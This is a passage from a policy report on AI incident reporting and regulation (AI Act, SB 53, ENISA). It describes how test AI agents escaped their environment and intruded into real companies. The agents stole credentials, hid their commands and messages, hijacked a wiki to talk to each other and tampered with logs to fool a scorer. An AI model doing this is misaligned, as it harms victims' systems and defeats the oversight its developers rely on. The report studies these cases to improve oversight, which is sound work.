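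| Systems reached | Machines that ran the intruder's code | Both sides | 41 servers |
| Accounts reached | Credentials taken, and how many the intruder used | Mainly the victim | 14 user credentials found online, plus production credentials and dozens of keys for outside services |
| Data read | Files or records, by type of data | Mainly the victim, but the developer may hold copies | Five customer datasets, four code repositories and some internal data |
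| Data changed | Files or records, and whether the change went live | Victim | One private repository, not live |
| Disruption | Hours, for each service | Victim | No published figure |
| Recovery cost | Staff hours and money | Victim | No published figure |
| Persistence of access | Hours from first access until the last stolen credential stopped working | Both sides | No published figure, but at least 57 hours of activity |
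| Onward effects | Other organisations harmed through the victim | Those organisations, and sometimes both sides | None reported |

The gaps are mostly in facts that only the victim knows. Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption this caused" without saying how long it lasted. It rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and hired outside specialists, but did not publish the cost. Even an honest developer could not fill in these fields, so a schema that took damage figures only from developers would underestimate the harm.

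Hugging Face and OpenAI also describe the stolen data in different units. Hugging Face counts five customer datasets, whereas OpenAI's report mentions ten rows from one dataset, a 16 MB archive and the 731 MB file. A "dataset" can be almost any size, so the record should include the number of files or rows and the kind of data they contained. Ten rows of medical records may matter far more than a large file of test questions. The agents copied the 731 MB file into OpenAI's environment, so the developer should also record whether it has deleted its copies.

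Persistence is easy to underestimate because an intruder may not need to leave anything running. On 13 July, agents stole a key from Artifactory, the software that supplied packages to OpenAI's test environment. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Between those dates, a search for malicious programs might have found nothing, even though the key material still gave access. The table therefore measures persistence until the last stolen credential stops working.

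A report should record onward effects, where harm spreads from the victim to others, separately from harm done on the way to the victim. The agents reached Hugging Face through a Modal customer's workspace and another company's user account, so those two were harmed earlier in the path. An onward effect would be, for example, a break-in at a company whose key the agents had found at Hugging Face. Hugging Face checked the software packages it distributes and found them clean, which ruled out one way for the harm to spread.

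### Severity scales

Many forms reduce all this to one severity rating, which depends heavily on what the scale measures. Guru and colleagues gave the group behind the espionage campaign 100 out of 100 on their AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Agarwal and Nene's severity scale measures only disruption. The spies wanted data and had no reason to disrupt anything, so the campaign would be at the bottom of that scale or not on it at all. The comparison is imperfect because ARiES rates attackers, not incidents, but a regulator choosing between the scales would face the same disagreement.

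The arithmetic matters too. ARiES adds its components together, whereas traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Suppose a regulator scores threat, AI contribution and impact from 0 to 10 for two cases:

| Case | Threat | AI contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test agent that breaks into a company, with no malicious person involved | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
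| Criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam emails | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 |

The test agent ranks first when the scores are added and last when they are multiplied. Guru and colleagues chose addition partly so that a case with no clear intent would still get a meaningful score, which makes their approach much better suited to incidents like those of 2026.

Vulnerability scores, such as the widely used CVSS, rate how dangerous a flaw is but not how much damage a particular attack did. For example, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which later received a CVE number, to replace a trusted file with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had used the file, but a CVSS score for the flaw would not reflect that finding.

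A regulator should therefore collect the individual measures and calculate severity itself with a published formula. If it later changed the formula, it could recalculate the old ratings, which would be impossible if companies had reported only "high" or "low".

### A linked record from each side

VERIS already handles incidents with several victims by allowing only one primary victim per record. *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* (Spitler, 2017) gives an example in which malware at a dental office captures a banking password, and thieves use it to wire $51,201 to Romania. Researchers enter this case as two linked records, one for the dental office and one for the bank. If both victims were in one record, an analyst might recommend a stronger login system to the dentist, although the bank controls the login page.

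For the Hugging Face intrusion, this would mean separate records for Hugging Face, Modal's customer, the owner of the other account, and OpenAI, whose systems the agents had attacked. Separate records would also settle much of the disagreement over when the incident began. VERIS defines initial compromise as the first point when an asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. That date would be 9 July for Modal's customer and 11 July for Hugging Face. For OpenAI it would be 26 June at the latest, when agents gained administrator access to Artifactory.

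VERIS describes an incident from the victim's standpoint, so the developer would need another record for facts that only it knows. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that in this case only the developer knew whose agents they were.

With records from both the developer and the victim, investigators can also partly check one against the other. Hugging Face recovered logs from the agents' base at Modal and, with the help of an AI model, deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted. Such logs may fill gaps in the developer's own. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents tried to tamper with the developer's logs to fool the test's scorer.

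The records need a shared identifier. The authority that receives the first report could issue one, and everyone else involved could quote it. This would not work if neither side knew about the other, as was the case until 20 July. The companies made the connection when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. A regulator could automate this by asking each side for a fingerprint of every stolen key, a short code that a program calculates from the key. Matching fingerprints would link the records without either company revealing the key.

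Each record should also have its own times, because the same word can refer to different events on the two sides.

| Time | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First access to Hugging Face | Not separately stated in its public summaries | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Detection | "Earlier this week", written on 16 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Containment | No exact time, but the last recovered action was at 14:14 on 13 July | First measures on 20 July, last related model shut down on 29 July |
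| Notification | Public on 16 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July |

Containment means keeping the intruder out for the victim and stopping the agents for the developer. Hugging Face announced that it had removed the intruder several days before OpenAI shut down the models responsible, and in the meantime agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems. If a report gave only one containment date, a regulator would not know that the agents could still have attacked someone else.

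### How much detail to publish

A detailed attack path can help defenders. For example, Elastic matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules that its customers could switch on immediately. But the same details can also help attackers.

The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence of how quickly agents can use such information. At 03:32 on 9 July, an agent posted full instructions for breaking into the Modal customer's workspace on the message board, and agents were running code there five hours later. The agents that regained access to Artifactory on 19 July also reused code from the earlier attack. In both cases the agents also had access to the right systems, so a published report might not be as useful, but both cases suggest that working code and live keys should stay out of public records.

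Tiered access would let different readers see different parts of a record. Security teams already label sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main levels. The right-hand column shows how a regulator could apply them.

| Label | Who may see the information | Parts of an incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Anyone | Developer, model version, dates, stages, damage |
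| Green | The wider security community, but not the public | Technique IDs, advice on detecting the attack |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Unfixed flaws, accounts and addresses the intruder used |
| Red | Named recipients only | Working attack code, live credentials, full transcripts |

A stricter version of amber excludes clients. The labels rely on recipients to respect them, so red material would still need secure storage. Each field should have its own label, because one label for the whole record would hide the damage figures along with the attack code. Each label should also have a review date, since a flaw may be safe to describe once every affected company has fixed it.

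People who receive the detailed version may have trouble analysing it. When Hugging Face gave the attack commands to commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. A regulator that planned to read thousands of records with AI would need a similar arrangement.

An experiment could help settle how much detail a record should include. Researchers would write three versions of the same incident record: one with only the attack's stages, one that adds technique IDs, and one with a full technical description. They would give each version to security teams and measure how many could detect a repeat of the attack. They would also give each version to AI agents in an isolated copy of the victim's systems, and compare how often those agents could repeat the attack with how often agents without a record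 could.

If technique IDs helped the security teams but not the agents, regulators could publish them. If the IDs helped neither, companies could leave them out. If they helped both, they should be shared only under the green or amber label. Researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved, because a stronger agent might reconstruct an attack from the stage names alone.

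## Which incidents the law requires developers to report, and to whom

A regulator can compare only the incidents reported to it. If the law requires reports only of deaths and disasters, a break-in will appear in the data only when a company chooses to report it. Vague thresholds also distort the totals, because a cautious developer will report more events than one that reads the law narrowly.

In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report incidents under the AI Act. According to Fischer and Presta, the United States has no federal law that clearly requires such reports, so the main US reporting requirements come from the states. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027.

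### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
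4. serious harm to property or the environment.

Unauthorised access is not itself on the list, so a break-in counts only if its consequences meet one of the conditions. That may depend on what the intruder found. If an agent copied patient records from a hospital, the incident would probably meet the third condition, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If it copied a company's source code, the developer would have to decide whether that was serious harm to property.

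Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must do so "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, also inform national authorities, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The duty is in force, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

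Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, normally within 15 days. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the report goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred or, if the exact place is unknown, where the deployer's business is located. The second rule would work poorly when an American developer deploys its own agent, since its business may be located outside the EU.

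In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) aims to align reporting with the OECD's framework wherever possible. Under the draft, an incident can be reportable even if the AI system causes the harm only indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis that causes harm only after a clinician acts on it. But the guidance is for high-risk systems, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out, so it does not settle what developers of general-purpose models must report.

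It is less clear whether Article 73 already applies. Its original start date was August 2026, but the EU has since postponed some duties for high-risk systems. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, for example, now starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Any delay to Article 73 matters little for the 2026 break-ins, which involved general-purpose models in tests and so raise questions mainly under Article 55.

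### Deadlines and report contents in the code of practice

"Without undue delay" is hard to enforce because it sets no specific deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act, and OpenAI has signed all of it.

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
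| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row matters most for security incidents because it lists a category that Article 3(49) leaves out. If the five days had started when OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, its first report would have been due by 25 July.

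The first report covers the incident's start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as data on near misses. Developers must keep the documentation for at least five years.

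These contents suit security incidents better than ETSI's AICIE does, because the chain of events could include the attack path and the root cause analysis covers safeguards. However, act legal lists no item for the date the developer discovered the incident, the date it told the victim, or exposure. Reports include near misses only when the developer can reasonably connect them to a serious incident, so the AI Office would not learn the total number of near misses.

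The Commission's template, published in November 2025, puts these items into a form. act legal notes that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, a regulator could mistake an early explanation for the final one, and Anthropic's first and later explanations of its break-ins differed greatly. A status field would let a program compare only final reports.

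The code also allows developers to cover similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. Anthropic could perhaps have filed one report on all its break-ins, while another developer might have filed a separate report for each victim. The AI Office should therefore count incidents rather than reports.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

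OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. One disagreement is about the harm. Fischer and Presta note that the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably involved no breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

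The other disagreement is over Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model from the Act before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the intrusion outside the reporting rules. OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the attack, which supports this view. It would also matter whether GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out the rest, was already on the EU market at the time.

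*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes, by contrast, that the Act did require a report in this case, but warns that it may not in future ones. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The argument that internal use counts is stronger for a model that staff already use in their daily work than for one that is only being tested.

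The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an escape, although the agents did reach real systems.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions do not give companies enough legal certainty. He argued that lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption covered models that break out of their tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said that an agent operating in the real world cannot fall into a "regulatory black hole".

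A duty to report makes more sense as policy, since a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. The wording of the Act gives less support to such a duty, particularly on harm. OpenAI's decision to report does not show that the Act required it, because a company may report out of caution. Until a court or lawmakers clarify the rule, a schema could include a field where the developer marks its report as mandatory, voluntary or uncertain. A regulator could then avoid penalising a company for reporting more than the law required.

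### What OpenAI reported and how the Commission responded

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

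Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case to the European Commission. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as reporting that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the filing. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not filed a report. Regnier's confirmation is the stronger evidence because he is a named official at the institution that receives the reports, but he would not say when the report arrived.

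This case shows that the law has little to do with which incidents get reported. OpenAI apparently reported the wiki takeover, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm from it. It did not report the RubyGems incident, even though researchers had described an attack there. A regulator that counted only formal reports would include the wiki takeover but miss the RubyGems incident.

The AI Office also sends developers formal requests for information. It sent the first to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Through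 these, it could learn of incidents that a developer has missed or chosen not to report.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

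By late November, a Commission spokesperson had given more detail on its questions. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

Even a basic comparison of two companies' incident counts depends on how each defines an incident. Anthropic could report its four incidents or the larger number of test runs in which a model broke into something. The Commission has not published its definition, if it gave one.

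Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete information. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to answer a direct request than to volunteer a report whose legal basis is unclear.

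### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", with four triggers:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
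4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

| Law | In force | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Any of the four | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services |
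| RAISE Act (New York) | From the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State of New York |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | From the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State of Illinois |

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth trigger could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each part of that trigger in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In July they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to bring about an attack on a real company. The hardest part to satisfy was the increase in catastrophic risk.

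Investigators later reported that the agents had tried to tamper with logs to fool the test's scorer, which strengthens the argument about deception but does less to establish the catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, so a dataset built only from mandatory state reports might contain none of the 2026 break-ins.

Even if the law did apply, it would require little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They would like reports to cover how hard it was for the model to escape, its prompts and incentives, how its safeguards differed from those of public models, and how long detection and repair took. Most of these details would also help a regulator compare developers.

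Arnold and Llerena criticise the threshold because an authority often needs a report before it can tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk. They propose requiring reports of events that reveal something new, such as an unexpected dangerous capability or a failed safeguard. That would cover most of the 2026 cases, but what counts as "unexpected" depends on what each developer expected. If the reports are used to compare companies, unauthorised access would be a clearer trigger.

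### A test of escalation criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well such thresholds work. They developed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on rules in fields such as public health and finance. An assessor goes through the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
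2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Did a model assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it caused irreversible damage that affects other countries?
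8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The possible results are to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it. For each of ten incidents, the researchers asked at which step the framework would have responded and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

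Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no response. The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code was escalated immediately at the third step. An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, led to an alert. Security researchers had obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from it in less than three minutes. An alleged ricin plot in India was discarded under the framework because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

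Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults that create blind spots in reporting laws.

| Fault | Example | How another field handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty starts only after harm | Under SB 53, stealing a model's weights is not enough by itself | Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization |
| The law looks at each incident alone | Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak | EU financial firms combine incidents that share a root cause |
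| Developers cannot measure the threshold, or only a disaster meets it | "Infringement" of fundamental rights in the EU, $1 billion in California | EU financial firms use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption |
| The harm has no clear start or end | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Financial firms track fraud losses and act when they exceed a set level |

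The first two faults matter most for security incidents. Developers can see that an agent has left its test environment but may not know what damage it did afterwards, so a rule that requires proof of harm may never apply. The second fault could hide a shared cause, such as the test environment that caused the incidents at four developers that worked with Irregular.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework and compared it with the laws, so they did not measure how many incidents the AI Act or SB 53 would miss. Their sample of ten incidents is small, and different assessors might have reached different results. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent about severity. Gomez and colleagues report that combining many small harms brought two incidents up to the threshold for escalation, but also that neither reached that level in any single category of harm.

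The researchers assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the public learned of the break-ins. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably lead to immediate escalation under their third criterion, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Like the SAFE draft, their framework does not take intent into account.

### The gap between the AI Office and ENISA

If an agent in a developer's test breaks into a European hospital, the developer may report it to the AI Office, while the hospital reports it to its national authority under NIS2. Neither authority would necessarily know that the other had a report on the same event, and ENISA would receive only an anonymised summary.

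The AI Act does little to connect them. Under Recital 78, the Commission should cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties. ENISA also has a seat on the Act's Advisory Forum. According to Uuk, the AI Office presented an overview of technological developments that included incidents at the Forum's November meeting. Such an overview is useful background but does not replace the incident reports.

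Article 78 requires the Commission to keep information it obtains under the Act confidential, but lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings. Arnold and Llerena point out that it also lets the Commission share information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The Act has no equally specific provision for sending serious incident reports to ENISA, and the Commission and ENISA do not appear to have published an agreement on sharing them. The Commission told MLex in September that it was working with ENISA on the break-ins, but did not say what data ENISA receives.

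ENISA's advisory group had recommended closer involvement a year earlier. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) called for standard terms and taxonomies across the EU, and for a grid showing which cybersecurity requirements the AI Act, NIS2 and other laws share. They also proposed a centre that would use existing channels to collect, analyse and share information about AI-related threats, vulnerabilities and incidents. That centre would be well suited to host a common schema.

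The group wanted ENISA to write guidance, checklists and templates for national institutions that receive notifications under the AI Act. It is unclear whether the group meant to include incident reports, because the paper calls these institutions "notified bodies", which under the Act are organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. The group also said many of its proposals would require collaboration with the AI Office. Its opinions do not bind ENISA or represent the agency's official position.

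ENISA (2026) published recommendations on frontier AI in July, but addressed them to national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers. It plans to refine them and align them with a Commission action plan, which would be a good place to set out how the AI Office and ENISA share incident data.

An agreement could cover only part of what a developer submits. The AI Office could give ENISA the incident's identifier, dates, developer, model version and attack stages, but withhold the transcripts. ENISA could then work with national authorities to look for damage reports that match the incident.

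## Whether figures from different developers can be compared

Even if ENISA received every report that developers send to the AI Office, counting the reports would not show whose models are safest. The number of incidents a developer reports depends on four quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share reported

The number of incidents a developer reports is the product of four terms: exposure, the incident rate, the share of incidents that the developer notices, and the share of those that it reports. If exposure is the number of agent runs, the incident rate is the average number of incidents per run. A regulator wants to know the incident rate, but a change in any of the four terms changes the count.

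Suppose two developers each carry out a million runs and report everything they find.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Share detected | 90% | 20% |
| Share reported | 100% | 100% |
| Expected number of reports | 9 | 6 |

Company B has three times as many incidents as Company A but looks safer because it misses most of them. A regulator that knew what share of its incidents each company detects could divide the reported counts by those shares to recover the actual totals of 10 and 30, but developers do not normally publish these shares and may not know them.

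The share of incidents that developers report can vary just as much. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying that AI companies "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour, including cases that don't look like conventional security incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how voluntary reporting in healthcare led to missing incidents and data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. Using several sources would also help a regulator estimate what developers leave out. If victims and researchers independently found ten of a developer's incidents, and the developer had reported seven of them, it would probably be noticing and reporting about 70% of its incidents.

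### Which runs to count

The rate depends heavily on which runs a developer counts as exposure, even though exposure looks like the easiest term to measure. There are three possible denominators in Anthropic's searches of its own records.

| What is counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 test runs reviewed in July | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
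| About 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The wider search gives a rate more than 2,500 times lower than the July review's, although both cover the same company and nearly the same incidents. Neither figure is a general incident rate. For the July review, Anthropic picked hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, so those tests were far riskier than the average run.

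The 481 million transcripts are a poor denominator because they include training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, in which the model probably had little reason to attack anyone. They also include subagents' logs, so one run can add several transcripts to the total. The 9.2 million are not much better, because a web address in a transcript does not prove that the model was online.

A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had instructions to attack something, a working internet connection and no production safeguards. Anthropic has not published that number. Counting hours would also help. The seven runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a developer whose runs last five minutes could have many more runs but less exposure.

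Incident rates can also depend on the tasks models are given. In Anthropic's January incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. The model tried to abort the task, then tried to give up seven more times before breaking into someone else's system. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. A developer with many faulty tests could therefore have a higher incident rate than a competitor running the same model on working tests.

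### Estimating what a search missed

Developers can estimate the share of incidents they detect by comparing two independent searches of the same transcripts. If each search finds ten incidents and five appear in both, each catches about half of all incidents, so the total is about 10 × 10 / 5, or 20.

For Anthropic's two searches, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3, or 4, which is weak evidence that no incidents are missing because the searches were not independent. Anthropic designed both, and it already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider one. Both searches also looked for signs of internet access, so they might have missed an attack on Anthropic's internal systems.

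Planting known cases would be more reliable. An outside body would mix transcripts of simulated break-ins into the developer's records, without telling the search team which ones they were, and count how many the team found. This requires fairly many planted cases. If Company B found two out of ten, its true detection share could be from about 3% to 56% (a 95% interval), so its six reports could represent between 11 and roughly 240 incidents. If it found 20 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 21 and 47 incidents.

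### What a schema must add

A form for comparing developers would need six additions, most of which the existing proposals lack.

| Addition | What the developer enters | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Runs and active hours, by type of task | More activity produces more incidents at the same rate. |
| Test or public use | Where each group of runs took place | A test may tell the model to attack something, which is rare in ordinary use. |
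| Safeguards in force | Each safeguard, on or off | Filters may stop an attack that the model would otherwise carry out. |
| Model capability | Score on a common hacking test | A weak model may try to break in and fail, which a count of break-ins would not show. |
| Search method | What the search looked for, who or what reviewed the results, and how many planted cases it found | A better search finds more incidents. |
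| Transcripts covered | Dates, share of all transcripts, and known gaps | An incident in an unsearched set cannot appear in the total. |

Most of this information belongs in a regular report, perhaps every quarter, because exposure includes all the runs in which nothing went wrong. The incident record would need only the details of the run in which the incident occurred. Developers might object that the number of runs reveals the scale of their research, so the regulator could keep the raw figures confidential and publish only the rates.

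### The precedent of automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, reported by 12 companies. CBS News' *Hundreds of automated vehicle crashes reported last year, many involving Teslas* reports that Teslas accounted for 273 of them and that NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare carmakers.

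PBS gives the fleet sizes of the two companies with the most crashes, which allow a rough calculation of their rates.

| | Tesla | Honda |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 273 | 90 |
| Vehicles with the system | About 830,000 | About 6 million |
| Crashes per 100,000 vehicles | 33 | 1.5 |

Tesla reported three times as many crashes as Honda, but its rate per vehicle was 22 times as high. Adjusting for fleet size may make the comparison worse. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others rely on owners to contact them, and an owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. PBS notes that Tesla's figure may be high because its cars send such data. The per-vehicle rate doesn't adjust for this difference in detection or for how far each car drove with the system on.

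Similarly, an AI developer that stores and searches every transcript will find more incidents than one whose agreements with business customers prevent it from storing their data.

The first NHTSA data had other problems. Companies had reported the severity of injuries in only 98 of the 392 crashes. One fatal crash was missing from the chart of injuries because the company had left a field blank. A carmaker and its supplier could both report the same crash, which is one reason NHTSA considered the number of reports "not a meaningful safety metric". According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency now gives matching reports a shared incident ID, but matching can fail if a company enters the wrong vehicle identification number.

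NHTSA still does not collect the information needed for a fair comparison. In its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency declined requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification, explaining that the order is an early-warning system and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had asked for standardised reporting of miles travelled.

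That decision makes sense if the aim is to find defects, because a single crash may justify an investigation. But it means that five years of mandatory reports still do not give the public crash rates by company. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year and estimates that each takes about two hours, so the basic form requires only modest work. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. This saves work but makes it harder to tell a company with no crashes from one that failed to report them.

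### ENISA's telecom statistics

ENISA already compiles incident statistics for telecoms. Operators report significant incidents to national authorities, which send ENISA a summary each year. Damage is measured in user hours lost, which is the number of affected users multiplied by the length of each incident. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) reports that the number of incidents rose from 156 in 2023 to 188 in 2024, while user hours lost fell from 3,906 million to 1,743 million.

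| Root cause | Incidents in 2024 | User hours lost (millions) | Millions of hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human errors | 35 | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 | 12.3 |

In ENISA's figures, system failures caused the most incidents, but natural phenomena caused the most user hours lost. A regulator of AI developers would also need measures of damage, such as hours of disruption or records altered, alongside the number of incidents. User hours lost don't account for how much service operators provided, so ENISA would have to divide them by the hours of service provided to get a rate.

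Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may be becoming more resilient, because more incidents have not led to more lost hours. Changes in reporting could also explain this, since most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which would add many small incidents to the count. Naydenov and colleagues advise caution about trends for this reason. A few very large failures may also have made 2023 unusually bad, as faulty software changes and updates alone accounted for 2,731 million of the hours lost that year.

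The report also has errors that would be unacceptable in a ranking of companies. It gives the number of third-party failures in 2023 as 52 in one place and 38 in another, so the increase to 65 in 2024 was either 25% or 71%. ENISA should publish the data and calculations behind any comparison of AI developers so that others can catch such mistakes.

Only one of the 2024 incidents in the report was a near miss, which suggests that a system built around significant incidents collects very little information about near misses. Since 2012, 28% of the technical causes of malicious incidents have fallen under "other", so ENISA wants to update its categories.

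ENISA anonymises its telecom incident data, and its public tool hides the operator and the country. The agency has long compared causes, services and years, but its telecom reports therefore do not rank companies.

### How ENISA could run a comparison

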